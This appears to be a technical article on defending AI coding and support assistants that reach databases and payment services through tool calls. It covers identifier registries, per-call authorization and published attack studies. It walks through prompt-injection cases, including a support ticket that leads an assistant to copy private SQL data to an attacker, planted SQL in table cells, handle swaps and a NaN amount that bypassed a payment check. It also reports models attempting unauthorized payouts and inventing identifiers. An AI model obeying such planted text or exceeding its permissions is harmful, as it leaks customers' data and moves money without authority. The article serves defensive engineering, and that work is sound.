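In the demonstration, a developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains instructions to the assistant. The assistant follows them, reads private data and writes it into the ticket, where the attacker can see it. According to the people who discovered the attack, quoted in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025), this was possible because the assistant used an account called `service_role`, which bypasses row-level security, PostgreSQL's rules about which rows each user may see.

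Supabase replied that MCP does not bypass these rules, but that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did here. Both descriptions are accurate, because the database enforced its rules wherever they applied, and they did not apply to `service_role`. Checking the SQL text would not have helped much, because each query was valid and the developer was entitled to run it.

Supabase's current server has a read-only mode, which the company recommends enabling by default. It runs the SQL as a PostgreSQL user that has no right to change data, so the restriction doesn't depend on recognizing dangerous text. This mode would have blocked the write to the ticket, but it would not have stopped the assistant from reading the private data, which another tool in the same session might then have sent elsewhere. Supabase calls prompt injection its main concern even in read-only mode and advises developers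 never to connect agents directly to production data. A shop can't follow that advice if its support assistant has to answer questions about real orders.

### How far the partial remedies go

Many developers start by telling the model in the prompt which tables the user may read. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, measured how well this works when nobody is attacking. They took three standard sets of database questions, invented plausible job roles with permissions for each database, and listed each role's permissions in the prompt. The model had to write a query within those permissions or refuse.

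GPT-5 broke the rules relatively rarely on the easiest collection, and every model did worse on the two harder ones. A small model specialized in SQL wrote a forbidden query in 65% of cases on one of those. Some models reasoned correctly about the permissions but still wrote queries that violated them. Training models on such examples helped only a little.

Models also do poorly against planted text. Wang and colleagues ran the same agent software with four models and tested each against 25 attacks that planted SQL in table cells and column comments. The attacks had some unauthorized effect 48% of the time with GPT-5.2, 44% with Sonnet 4.6, and 24% each with Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Newer flagship models have replaced these and may well do better, but the ranking is a reason not to assume that a stronger model is safer for this task.

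None of the 25 attacks succeeded against two other systems, the open-source agent DeepAnalyze and the commercial product Databricks Genie. The researchers credit Genie's persistent policy instructions, because the agent often cited its policy when it refused. Databricks' own permission system also limited what the agent could reach, so the test doesn't show how much the instructions contributed. Genie was less robust against resource-heavy queries. Of the requests designed to provoke one, 24% used more than five times the time or tokens of a normal request.

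**Keyword blocking** is the easiest check to write and the easiest to get wrong. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* describes an MCP database server whose read-only mode tested whether the text began with `SELECT`, so a second statement of any kind could follow.

A longer list of forbidden words has a similar weakness, because PostgreSQL has many features and the developer must think of every dangerous one. AWS published two bulletins about its own PostgreSQL server for MCP in September 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) describes an incomplete list of disallowed inputs, which let an attacker change data despite the read-only setting by placing SQL in content that a legitimate user's session processed. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) concerns a PostgreSQL statement that passes data to an outside program. On some self-managed databases, an attacker could use it to run commands on the database's host machine,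 but only through a database account with unusually broad rights, such as a superuser.

AWS fixed both flaws but calls a dedicated account with minimal rights "the strongest control", because the database then enforces the limit whatever SQL it receives. AWS keeps the blocklist as an additional layer.

**Parsing and rewriting.** A parser breaks the query down into its parts, so it can't mistake a column named `deleted_at` for a command to delete. It also lets the server change the query. If the clerk has order 1182 open and the model asks for all payments, the server can replace the table with a narrower one:

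```
SELECT amount, paid_on
FROM (SELECT * FROM payments WHERE order_id = 1182) AS case_payments
```

The outer query can now read only two rows, regardless of any instructions in the letter. The order number has to come from the clerk's session, because the model could write any number.

Rewriting is the most useful of the four remedies for protecting confidentiality, but it depends on a complete list of sensitive tables and a parser that interprets SQL exactly as the database does. If a developer lists `payments` but forgets a view (a stored query that behaves like a table) containing the same data, queries can still reach that data through the view. The trade site Forkast reports a 2026 bypass of another server, Postgres MCP Pro, and advises operators to use an account without file-reading rights and to watch for queries that call file-reading functions where a table name would normally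 go. Such a query is a `SELECT` that changes nothing, so a rule that allows only `SELECT` statements would not block it.

*GRID* (2026) applies the check earlier, while the model is still writing. Software limits each next word to those that the grammar and the user's role allow, so the model can't write a `DELETE` for a read-only role or name a table that doesn't exist. The paper also proves that no left-to-right filter of this type can enforce permissions on individual columns. An SQL query lists its columns before its tables, so when the model writes `email`, the software can't yet determine whether this is a supplier's public address or a customer's private one. Column permissions therefore have to be checked after the query is complete.

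In the study by Pedro and colleagues, a second model acting as a judge detected 99.55% of 1,120 malicious prompts, missing about five, and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. But the prompts came from the team's own analysts and from automatic variations on their work, and the analysts hadn't written them to fool this judge. A real attacker can keep adjusting the text until it passes.

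As the judge, GPT-3.5 caught 55% of a smaller set when it was given only the query results, 88% when it was also given the user's question, and 100% when it had to write out its reasoning first. The same change lowered GPT-4's score from 98% to 93%. Supabase tried similar classifiers and warnings around query results, and found that they reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it.

In this design, the judge reads results after the query has run, so it can keep planted text away from the main model but can't stop the query from deleting a table.

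None of the four remedies reliably catches an honest mistake. A query that mistakenly counts cancelled refunds is valid SQL, stays within the clerk's permissions and shows no sign of an attack. A developer who writes and tests a named query in advance can find that error before a clerk relies on the number.

### Questions about a tool that accepts query text

A reviewer who finds an argument named `sql` or `query` in a tool definition should ask the developer:

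1. Which database account runs the query, and what could a person do if they logged in with it directly? The answer should come from the database's list of granted rights, not from the tool's description.
2. What makes the tool read-only? If it's code that inspects the text, the reviewer should assume that someone will find a statement it misses.
3. Can one call contain several statements, and can a setting changed in one call affect the next user?
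4. Does the database know which clerk is asking, or does it see the same account every time?
5. Which of the tables contain text from customers or suppliers? Delivery notes, reviews and support tickets all count.
6. Can anything in the same session carry results to an outsider? A tool that writes to a support ticket can do this as well as one that sends email.
7. What does the filter or rewriter do with SQL that it can't parse? It should reject the query.
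8. What stops a query that has been running for ten minutes?

The developers can also read the tool's log to see which queries the shop uses. If most are the same few with a different order number, the clerks don't need a tool that accepts SQL, and the developers can write those few queries instead.

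## Issuing identifiers that a model can use

A model that no longer writes URLs or SQL still needs a way to refer to a particular letter, report or payment. The server gives it opaque identifiers and keeps a registry, a table that links each identifier to the resource or query it stands for.

### Who may add an entry

Only the server's own code should add entries to the registry. Some resources are the same for every clerk, such as the returns policy or the report on payments for one order, so developers can list them in a catalogue. Others depend on the case. When a clerk opens order 1182, the server finds the letters and payments that belong to it and adds an entry for each one the clerk may see.

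Search needs more care because the model supplies the search words. The server should apply the clerk's permissions before it counts or ranks the results, since a reply like "14 letters found, 3 shown" reveals that the other 11 exist. A search also lets the model add identifiers to its own list. A clerk may have permission to read thousands of letters, and a planted instruction could make the model search for another customer's letters. The agents in the hotel experiment by Baig and colleagues similarly fetched figures for hotels outside their task. The shop can limit the search to the open case and let the clerk widen it with a button that the model can't press.

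The server must never create an entry from a URL that the model supplies. If a tool like `register_document(url)` returns `doc_12`, the model can register an attacker's address and then read `doc_12`, which is no safer than calling `fetch_url` on that address. Code that scans each incoming letter for links and registers them as attachments has the same flaw, though it is harder to notice, because the customer wrote those links. If the letter came with a real attachment, the server can create the entry from the file store's own record of the file.

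The server should also choose the identifier's value. In an experiment in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), GPT-6 Sol had to pick requests for human review, and its picks depended on patterns in the identifiers. It picked none of the 989 requests that fitted neither of two such patterns. Anyone who worked out such a pattern could escape review by supplying an identifier the model was unlikely to pick, or by resubmitting a request until it received one.

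### What an entry records

Partway through the clerk's conversation about order 1182, the shop's registry might contain these rows:

| Identifier | Resource | Permitted actions | User | Conversation | Created | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `doc_7` | File 50931 in the letter store | read | clerk 14 | 88213 | 10:02 | 12:02 |
| `rep_3` | Query `payments_for_order` | run | clerk 14 | 88213 | 10:02 | 12:02 |
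| `pay_2` | Payment 774120 at the card processor | read, refund | clerk 14 | 88213 | 10:05 | 10:20 |

The server created the first two rows when the clerk opened the case. It created the third later, when the model ran `rep_3` for order 1182 and the server gave each of the two payments in the result its own identifier. If the clerk decides to refund the duplicate, the model passes `pay_2` to the refund tool and never handles the card processor's number for the payment.

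The permitted actions prevent a letter's identifier from working in the refund tool, and prevent a planted instruction from making the assistant delete a document that the clerk only wanted to read. The user column stops another clerk from using `pay_2` after finding it in a copied chat. If the same clerk has two orders open in separate conversations, the user column doesn't stop the model in one from using a payment from the other, but the conversation column does. The server must take the user and conversation values from the clerk's login and the application's own records, because the model can write anything in a tool argument.

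The creation time helps a reviewer match a row to the log, and the expiry time limits how long a forgotten row stays usable. A row records only what the server allowed when it was created, so the server still checks the clerk's current rights at every call.

The description that the model sees beside the identifier can also be a problem. "Customer's letter, order 1182" is safe because the server builds it from the document type and the order number. If the server used the letter's subject line instead, a customer could put an instruction into the list of documents, and the model would read it before opening anything.

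### Random values and the odds of a guess

The simplest identifier to reason about is a long random value, such as a version 4 UUID (a standard 36-character format). It contains no information about the resource, and the server can revoke it by deleting the row that maps it to the resource.

Suppose an attacker can call the server and tries values at random. An identifier with $b$ random bits has $2^b$ possible values. If $n$ of them are live, each guess finds one with probability $n/2^b$, and the chance that at least one of $g$ guesses succeeds is at most

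$$P \le \frac{g \times n}{2^b}$$

A version 4 UUID has 128 bits, of which the format fixes six and leaves 122 random. If an attacker makes a billion guesses against a million live identifiers, the chance of finding one is at most $10^{15} / 2^{122}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. Those guesses would take about 12 days at a thousand a second, and an attacker who continued at that rate for the age of the universe would still have less than one chance in a billion of success.

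The bound holds only if the values come from a cryptographically secure random generator. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) recommends at least 128 random bits for servers that have no login, because the identifier is all those servers can check. It gives version 4 UUIDs as an example, though they have only 122 random bits. A guess is therefore 64 times more likely to succeed, which hardly matters when the chance is this small.

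The sample identifiers in the same document, such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, are much easier to guess. If the last six characters are hexadecimal digits, there are only about 17 million possible values, so with a million identifiers live, about one guess in 17 would succeed. Alexander uses them as illustrations and doesn't recommend that length, but developers do copy examples like these.

The calculation doesn't apply to sequential numbers, because the attacker doesn't need to guess at random. Someone who receives ticket number 48210 can be almost sure that 48209 exists, and adding digits doesn't change this. Sequential numbers are still common. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* includes a survey of the identifiers that tool interfaces show to agents that found sequential ticket and issue numbers, several formats built from timestamps, and random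 UUIDs.

Time-based identifiers differ in how hard they are to guess. A version 7 UUID starts with its creation time in milliseconds, followed by up to 74 random bits. That many random bits make it impractical to guess, although anyone who sees the UUID can tell when the server created it. A bare message timestamp has no random part.

### Tokens that contain their own data

A server can also put the fields of the registry row into the identifier. It writes the resource, user, permitted actions and expiry time as text, computes a signature over that text with a secret key, and joins the two into a token. When the token comes back, the server recomputes the signature. If anyone has changed a character, the signatures don't match and the server rejects the token.

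This needs no table, and any server with the key can check a token that another server issued. Revoking a token is harder, because the server has no row to delete. It must either keep a list of cancelled tokens, which requires a table again, or wait for the token to expire.

A signature also doesn't hide a token's contents. The post announcing the protocol's release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes a sample of `requestState`, a value that a server sends to the client application and receives back when the client retries a call. Although the sample looks like random characters, it is text in base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, and it decodes to a step number and a list of three files. A token like this for the shop's letter would reveal the file store's internal numbering, so it wouldn't be opaque by the usual definition. The server can fix that by encrypting the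 token with a method that also detects changes.

The sample also has no signature, so a server that trusted it would accept an altered version. Pik (2026) warns about this in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, giving the example of someone changing a transaction's amount or recipient before the value returns to the server.

Tokens are also long, and the model has to reproduce every character. A common type of signature takes 43 characters in base64 before the server adds any data.

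### Short aliases

The shop's `doc_7` is an alias, a short label that is valid in only one conversation. Guessing an alias doesn't expose documents from other conversations, because the server looks it up within the current conversation, which is identified by the application and not by the tool call. If an outsider sends `doc_7`, it refers to nothing. If another clerk sends it, she gets the seventh document in her own list, or an error. If a planted instruction makes the model try every number from `doc_1` to `doc_500`, the model finds only what the server had already offered it.

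OWASP's per-session reference maps work on the same principle. This approach relies entirely on the filter that decides what goes into the table. If the filter lets in a forbidden resource, the model can reach it on the first try, whereas a random identifier would at least have stayed hidden until something revealed it.

The server shouldn't reuse an alias within a conversation. If `doc_3` expires and the server assigns it to a new letter, `doc_3` in earlier messages still refers to the old one, and the model can't reliably tell the two apart.

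| | Random value and table | Signed or encrypted token | Alias for one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | One row per identifier | None, apart from the key | A small table per conversation |
| Revocation | Delete the row | Keep a list of cancelled tokens, or wait for expiry | Delete the row or the whole table |
| What it reveals | Nothing | All its data if only signed, its approximate length if encrypted | Roughly how many items the server has listed |
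| Use across several servers | They need a shared table | They need the key | They need the conversation's table |
| Effect of a copying error | Almost certainly an error message | An error message | Possibly the wrong item |

A shop can use both long random identifiers and aliases. The server that holds the payments issues the identifiers, and the application that talks to the model replaces them with aliases, then translates them back before it forwards a call. The shop already runs a database, so avoiding a database table is a poor reason for it to choose tokens. Tokens make more sense when several companies' servers have to accept each other's identifiers.

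### Handles in the Model Context Protocol

The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol made server-issued identifiers the standard way to track state between calls. Earlier versions used sessions, in which a server sent the client a session ID in an HTTP header and the client repeated it with each request. The server could store a shopping cart or an open browser under that ID without the model seeing the ID. The revision removed sessions, and its list of changes tells servers to use "explicit, server-minted handles passed as ordinary tool arguments" instead.

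For example, a `create_basket` tool returns a `basket_id`, and the model passes that value to `add_item`. The protocol has no special type for a handle. The handle is a string in one tool's result and another tool's arguments, so the protocol doesn't enforce any rules about it.

Alexander's main complaint in SEP-2567, the proposal behind this change, is that nobody could predict how long a session would last. ChatGPT started a new one for every tool call. Most desktop programs started one at launch and kept it until they closed, and web clients typically started one per page load. A server that stored a cart in the session might therefore lose it before the next call, or share it among every conversation in a window.

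A session also allowed only one of each kind of resource. Alexander describes an agent that sends several subagents to research products. They should all add to one cart, but each needs its own browser. If they share a session, they interfere with each other's browsing, but with separate sessions they can't share the cart. With handles, the first agent creates one cart and passes its identifier to the subagents, and each subagent creates its own browser.

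His third reason is efficiency. A server could offer different tools in different sessions, so a client had to request the tool list again for every subagent and every server. Without sessions, the client can request each server's list once and reuse it.

The change broke less than it might have. Alexander cites an automated survey of 1,000 open-source servers, which found that 90.0% never referred to the session ID and only 2.5% stored application data under it. Many large services already used explicit identifiers, such as GitHub's pull request numbers and Stripe's customer IDs. The project also maintains that handles work better than hidden sessions because "the model can see the handle and thread it between tools" (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but the release announcement doesn't include a measurement of this.

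Under the MCP revision, a server no longer receives a session ID, so it can't attach conversation-level aliases to one. Few clients had matched sessions to conversations anyway. The application that runs the conversation can still identify it, so the application can keep the alias table and send the server the long handle.

### The protocol's advice and the case against visible handles

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack in which a server issues a handle to one user, an attacker obtains or guesses it, and the server acts on the first user's data because it never checks who is calling. Servers must not treat possession of a handle as authentication. The guidance recommends secure random handles that expire. It also recommends storing data under a combined key, `<user_id>:<handle>`, with the user ID taken from the verified login, so that a different user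 who presents the same handle finds no data.

The guidance also warns against sequential identifiers. The warning makes sense for handles that share one space across all users, where a missing access check would let someone reach everyone's data by counting through the handles. Aliases such as `doc_7` avoid this because each conversation has its own table, provided the developer includes the conversation in the lookup.

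Pik objects that a handle in a conversation can end up wherever the conversation is copied, such as a support ticket, a Slack message or a shared transcript. The old session ID was never in the model's context, so the model couldn't leak it. She also describes an attack in which a malicious tool result contains an identifier the attacker chose, and the model uses it in the next call instead of the correct one. Pik works for Backslash Security, which sells software for monitoring agents, and she wrote in May 2026, before the final text came out.

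If the server checks the user on every call, a leaked identifier doesn't give access by itself. Pik's warning that whoever has the string can gain access applies only to servers that don't make this check. Alexander compares handles to the IDs of Google documents, which appear in links and browser histories while an access list decides who can open the document. He adds that session IDs weren't safe either. The protocol's Python library accepted a session ID without checking that the same user had created the session, so anyone with a login and a leaked ID could take over the session. SiliconANGLE likewise reports that removing sessions closed off a way to impersonate users.

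The swap is harder to prevent. If an instruction in a letter leads the model to use a handle from another customer's case, the call fails because the registry has no such row for this conversation. But if the instruction leads the model to refund `pay_1` instead of `pay_2`, the lookup succeeds because both rows belong to the right clerk and conversation. File sharing adds another gap, because an attacker can share a folder with the clerk and then get the model to save private data in it.

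In *MCP Is Growing Up*, Jones (2026) supports the change but cautions that a handle that works as "a magic token with unlimited power" only moves the risk elsewhere. Akamai's Maxim Zavodchik says more broadly in SecurityWeek that critical security boundaries now depend on how developers implement their servers. For the shop, this means a reviewer can't treat support for the new protocol as evidence that the checks exist.

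### How often models get identifiers wrong

A model can invent an identifier or miscopy a real one. Alexander expects neither to cause much trouble, because models already handle file paths, commit hashes and UUIDs, and he thinks current models do so reliably, though he doesn't cite any tests.

There is fairly strong evidence that models invent identifiers when they have no list to choose from. In *The Semantic Training Gap*, Chethan (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3-32B 72 ordinary questions about simulated factories and warehouses. When the tools accepted any text as an identifier, the model made one up in 31 calls (43%), such as `BOND-1` for a bonding station whose real identifier was `S4`. It made none up when each tool listed its valid identifiers.

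Chethan acknowledges that the 43% is specific to one fairly small model. His table counts 27 empty results separately from the 31 invented identifiers, but his text includes them among the 31. His more useful finding is that when a query for `BOND-1` returned no rows, the assistant reported that the bonding station had no defects, although that station had the worst record on the line that week. A server should therefore return an error for an unknown identifier, never an empty result.

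*StateMirror* (2026) found similar behaviour in coding agents. Among 9,595 tool calls based on false assumptions, more than 85% involved files or Python names. Agents that recovered took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens to make a valid call again. In 30.3% of cases, the agent never retried.

For copying errors, Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* advises developers to replace UUIDs with meaningful names or even with numbers counted from zero, because this makes Claude more precise in retrieval tasks. It doesn't give figures, but Hale, in *Using UUIDs in prompts is bad*, does. He asked Claude Haiku to sort 200 items into 100 classes and counted misspelled identifiers, missing identifiers and wrong totals:

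| Identifiers in the prompt | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| UUIDs | 29 errors | 68 errors |
| Whole numbers | 7 errors | 5 errors |
| UUIDs that code replaced with numbers and restored afterwards | 5 errors | 6 errors |

With half as many items, the three methods did about equally well. The larger Opus 4 reached 100% accuracy with numbers and 80% with UUIDs. The test was small, with two runs per method, the models are from 2025, and Hale's company sells a tool for this kind of work. But the difference in token use doesn't depend on the model's ability. Hale counted 24 tokens for a UUID and one for a number below 1,000.

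More recent tests suggest that newer models copy random values well, whatever their length. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 on strings of 30 to 3,000 characters. The models copied random letters almost flawlessly. They often failed on long runs of the same letter, writing too many, stopping early or, in Qwen's case, sometimes returning nothing. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy also fell when a string contained more exact repeats of a short pattern.

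Both groups attribute this to how models seem to copy. The model finds earlier text that resembles what it has just written and continues from there, so when several places look alike, it can continue from the wrong one. Neither group tested identifiers in tool calls, but the explanation suggests avoiding numbers with many leading zeros and lists in which every identifier starts the same way. Version 7 UUIDs from the same millisecond, for example, share their first 12 digits.

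Copying long lists is a separate problem. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested how accurately models copied lists of numbers. On average, they reproduced 63% of the numbers exactly in lists of 100, 16% in lists of 300 and 7% in lists of 500, and no model copied a list of 300 perfectly. The models tested were weaker than today's best, and choosing one identifier is easier than copying hundreds. Still, if a clerk wants a report on 300 orders, the server can register the whole set and give the model one identifier for it.

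If the shop controls the application, it can list the current identifiers in the tool's definition as the only values the argument accepts, as Chethan did. The new MCP rules limit this, because a server's tool list can vary with the user's permissions but can't change because of an earlier call. So an MCP server has to return new identifiers in tool results and reject any other value itself. It should also offer a tool that lists the current identifiers, since an application may drop them when it summarizes a long conversation.

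Mistakes in short aliases are harder to detect than mistakes in long identifiers. A mistake in a UUID almost certainly matches nothing, so the server returns an error. If the model writes `doc_1` instead of `doc_7`, the server returns the wrong letter without an error. Including the description with every result makes such mistakes easier to notice. For refunds, the shop can require the order number as well as `pay_2` and refuse the call if they don't match. This catches accidental mistakes, but not a planted instruction that supplies a matching pair.

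## Resolving an identifier and authorizing the call

The resolver is the server code that turns an identifier into a request. It looks up the registry entry, checks whether this user may perform this action with these values, and builds the request from parts the server already holds. This check is called per-call authorization because the server must make it on every call.

Suppose the clerk now knows that the customer paid twice for order 1182 and asks the assistant to refund the duplicate. The model calls `refund_payment` with `pay_2` as the payment and 4500 as the amount in cents.

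### The resolver, step by step

1. Validate the format. The tool must exist, and the arguments must have the expected names and types, with nothing extra. A web address in the payment field fails here.
2. Take the clerk's identity from the login, and the conversation number from the application's own records. Neither may come from an argument.
3. Look up the identifier together with the user and the conversation. An expired row counts as missing.
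4. Check the action and the values. The row must permit refunds, the clerk must still have the right to issue them, and the payment must have at least 4500 cents left to refund.
5. Check the limits on calls and amounts.
6. Build the request. The host and path come from the server's configuration and the payment number, 774120, from the registry row. Only the amount comes from the model, and the server sends it as a number in the request body, where it can't alter the address.
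7. Send the request with credentials that only the server holds, and follow a redirect only if a developer approved its destination in advance.
8. Remove internal addresses from the reply. The safest way is to copy the fields the clerk needs, such as the amount and status, into a new result and leave out everything else.
9. Log the decision, with the real reason for any denial.

In code, the resolver might look like this:

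```
def resolve(call, login, conversation):
    try:
        tool = TOOLS[call.name]
        id, values = tool.parse(call.input)
        row = registry.find(id, login.user, conversation)
        require(tool.action in row.actions)
        require(policy.allows(login.user, tool.action, row.resource, values))
        limits.reserve(login.user, row, values)
        request = tool.build(row.resource, values)
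        log("allowed", call, login.user, row)
    except AnyError as reason:
        log("denied", call, login.user, reason)
        return "This item is not available."
```

    reply = send(request, tool.credentials, tool.approved_redirects)
    return tool.public_fields(reply)
```

Here `registry.find` raises an error unless a live row matches all three values, and `require` raises an error if its condition is false. The code logs the decision before it sends anything, so if the log is down, the refund doesn't happen.

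`limits.reserve` checks the allowance and sets aside this call's share in one step. If these were separate steps, two refunds that arrived together could both pass the check before either counted against the allowance. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a monitor that works this way and keeps the reservation if it can't tell whether the action went through. Similarly, `send` is outside the `try` block so that the resolver doesn't report a denial when the card processor doesn't answer, because the customer may already have the money.

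A customer's letter may contain web addresses. The resolver can leave them in the text, since the clerk asked to read the letter and the model has no tool to fetch them.

### Errors and old permissions

Any error in the first half of the code, even an unexpected one, leads to a denial. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists this among the properties of an authorization function. For example, the function denies the call if the agent's credentials have expired or the policy is unavailable. The same inputs must also always give the same decision, which rules out asking a model, and the tool must be unable to run without this authorization. For the shop, the last condition means that only the resolver may hold the card processor's key.

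*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes checks that enforce rules such as who may cancel a booking. If a check crashes, the software records the error and lets the call through, so that a bug in a check never blocks legitimate work. This is reasonable when the goal is to catch a model's accidental mistakes. But when the call moves money, an attacker can bypass the check by finding an input that crashes it.

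`policy.allows` also has to check the clerk's current rights on every call instead of reusing an earlier result. The registry row for `pay_2` is created at 10:05 and expires at 10:20. If a manager withdraws the clerk's right to issue refunds at 10:10, a resolver that relies on the earlier check will keep issuing them for another ten minutes.

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, measured how common this shortcut is. Their software looked for an authorization check on the paths in a server's code from a tool call to a sensitive operation, and they ran some servers to confirm the result. Of 6,137 MCP servers, 2,846 (46.4%) had no check, or reused an earlier authorization without establishing who was calling. In the more common pattern, the server authorizes once, stores the credentials and then serves anyone who can reach it. This may do little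 harm on a laptop with one user, but it is riskier on the shop's server, which works for many clerks.

### The same reply for "not found" and "not allowed"

The code returns one message for every denial. Web servers often return status code 404 for a resource that doesn't exist and 403 for one the caller isn't allowed to access. API Handyman's *Choosing HTTP status codes Series* reports a Twitter poll in which 54% of respondents would send a 403 for a resource that exists but belongs to someone else, and 24% would send a 404.

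A 403 response leaks information because it confirms that the resource exists. If a tool returns "not allowed" for order 1183 and "not found" for order 9000, a caller can step through the numbers and work out how many orders the shop has taken. If the tool accepted email addresses, the caller could find out which ones belong to customers. The HTTP standard lets a server send a 404 instead when it "is not willing to disclose that one exists". JFrog's *Hide Existence of Unauthorized Resources* documents a setting that does this for the company's software repositories, which is off by default.

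Even when the error messages are identical, response times can reveal whether a payment exists. A server that first finds a payment and then checks its owner does more work for a forbidden payment than for a nonexistent one. The resolver avoids most of this difference by searching for the identifier, user and conversation together, so a search for another clerk's payment returns no match, just as it would for a nonexistent one.

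*KAIJU* (2026) argues more broadly for uninformative errors. Its system reports only that a step failed. In an ordinary agent, the reason for a refusal goes back into the conversation, and the model can rephrase the call or try another tool until something works.

With only a generic error message, the model can't correct honest mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to give specific messages for format errors, such as "the amount must be a whole number", because these depend only on what the caller sent and on rules already in the tool's definition. Any error that depends on the shop's data should get the generic message, returned as an error and not as an empty result.

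### A valid identifier that belongs to someone else

Hiding a resource's address does not protect the resource if the server accepts an identifier from anyone without checking whether the caller is authorized. OWASP warned about this flaw under the name insecure direct object reference (IDOR), and it can affect opaque identifiers despite the word "direct".

Imagine that the shop opens the assistant to customers and gives each document a long random identifier. Ana has a problem with her order and posts a copy of her conversation on a forum, identifier included. Ben copies the identifier and asks his own assistant to read the document. His model calls `read_document`, and the developer has written the lookup like this:

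```
row = registry.find(id)
```

The row exists, so the server fetches Ana's letter with its own login and Ben reads it. Ben did this without guessing anything or learning the file store's address or the file's number. The model did what he asked, so prompt injection played no part. If the resolver does the lookup with `registry.find(id, login.user, conversation)`, the server finds no row for Ben and returns the usual message.

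The values passed with an identifier can have the same flaw. If a planted instruction makes the model run `rep_3` for order 1183, the lookup succeeds because the report belongs to the clerk. Only the check on values, which compares 1183 with the order the clerk has open, can stop the call.

When the server already knows a value, it's better not to have the model supply it. Microsoft's *LLM Prompt Injection Considerations With Tool Use* (2024) gives the example of a tool that searches a customer's transactions. In the first version, the model fills in the dates, the search text and the user ID. The application gives the model the correct ID, but a user can claim a different one in the question, and the model may use that one instead. In the second version, the tool definition has no field for the user ID, and ordinary code takes it from the login. The shop's report could likewise take the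 order number from the open case.

The harm the first version can do depends on whose authority the server uses. If the server calls the transaction service on behalf of the signed-in user, and that service checks permissions, the service will deny access to another customer's records. If the server uses one account for everyone, an attacker can retrieve customers' records one by one. Microsoft recommends passing the user's identity to the service either way. The shop could do this with its own file store, but an outside card processor probably has no record of the shop's clerks, so the resolver's check is the only one for refunds.

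### What agent frameworks check by default

Mellafe Zuvic audited three frameworks that connect models to tools (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit) and found that none of them checks argument values against a policy by default.

LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check that the input has the right structure, and run it. Developers can attach callbacks, but these only monitor a call and can't block it. LlamaIndex confirms that the tool exists and calls it with whatever values the model supplied. If the model requests a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns an error message to the model but doesn't treat the attempt as a security event. All three let developers add human approval or other checks.

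Stripe's toolkit matters most for the shop because it handles payments. It limits which actions are available, and the Stripe key can have a restricted scope. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the model's values for the amount, currency, customer and payment. Mellafe Zuvic didn't examine Stripe's own remote MCP server, which may do more.

He describes these as design choices that leave the check to the application's developer, and he doesn't claim that any of the products has a vulnerability. The choices are defensible, since a general library can't have built-in rules for which refunds a particular shop allows. But a library could block any tool that moves money until the developer supplies a policy.

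The gap matters in practice because models do attempt unauthorized calls. In his sweep of 27 models, the average attempt rate was 0.603 for the cheaper models and 0.189 for the flagships, with wide variation within both groups. The older gpt-4o-mini attempted an unauthorized call every time, and gemini-3.1-pro-preview never did. These are rates of attempts in a sandbox, not of successful theft.

The wording of the attack also made a large difference. When the planted text simply asked for the action, mistral-large attempted it in 2.7% of trials, compared with 45.9% when the text presented the action as a step needed to finish the user's task. A shop that tests its assistant only with direct requests will therefore underestimate the risk.

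### ScopeGate and its tests

ScopeGate is Mellafe Zuvic's own answer to the gap. It's ordinary code that receives each proposed call and allows or denies it in five stages:

1. Scope: the policy must list the tool.
2. Authorization: each restricted argument must have a value from its permitted list.
3. Money ceiling: the amount must be a finite number between zero and a maximum.
4. Idempotency: an action that changes something must come with a key that identifies the operation, so that a repeat can't take effect twice.
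5. Default deny: ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a stage or causes an error.

The second stage provides most of the protection against planted text. An instruction in that text can change the account number in a call, but it can't add the number to the permitted list, because an operator wrote the list and the model has no access to it.

A shop would need to adapt this stage in two ways. The published algorithm checks only the arguments that have a list, so an argument goes unchecked if the developer forgets its list. It also ignores the user's identity, and the lists would have to differ between clerks. The shop's registry solves the second problem because each conversation has its own rows.

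The one real difference between the designs is that Mellafe Zuvic wants the permitted values fixed for the whole conversation, while the shop's registry adds payments as the clerk works. This relaxation seems acceptable as long as the new rows come from the shop's database under the clerk's permissions and stay within the open case.

In a simulated payment system, LangChain ran a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. ScopeGate denied the same call because the account wasn't on the list. In a separate test with a live model, Latam-GPT attempted an unauthorized payout in all 10 trials, and ScopeGate denied each attempt.

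He then ran 48 fixed attacks, and ScopeGate allowed none of them. They included changes of letter case, invisible characters, look-alike letters, values of the wrong type, misspelled tool names and strange amounts. Most of these were likely to fail against an exact list, because a disguised account number is just another value that isn't on it.

It's easy to read too much into a score like 0 of 48. Suppose each attack had the same probability $p$ of getting through, independently of the others. The chance that all 48 fail is $(1-p)^{48}$, and the largest $p$ that leaves this chance at 5% is

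$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/48} \approx 0.06$$

ScopeGate now stops all 48 attacks, but this result can't be used to estimate its failure rate against other attacks, because the author wrote the 48 himself and corrected the code after one of them succeeded. If they had been a random sample of possible attacks, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence.

The attack that succeeded used NaN ("not a number"), a value that represents undefined results. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. An early version of ScopeGate denied a payment only if the amount was greater than the maximum, so a payment of NaN passed. The corrected code requires the amount to be finite and within the range, a test that NaN fails. The same bug is possible in any check that looks for bad values and lets everything else through. The shop can avoid this case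 by accepting amounts only as whole numbers of cents.

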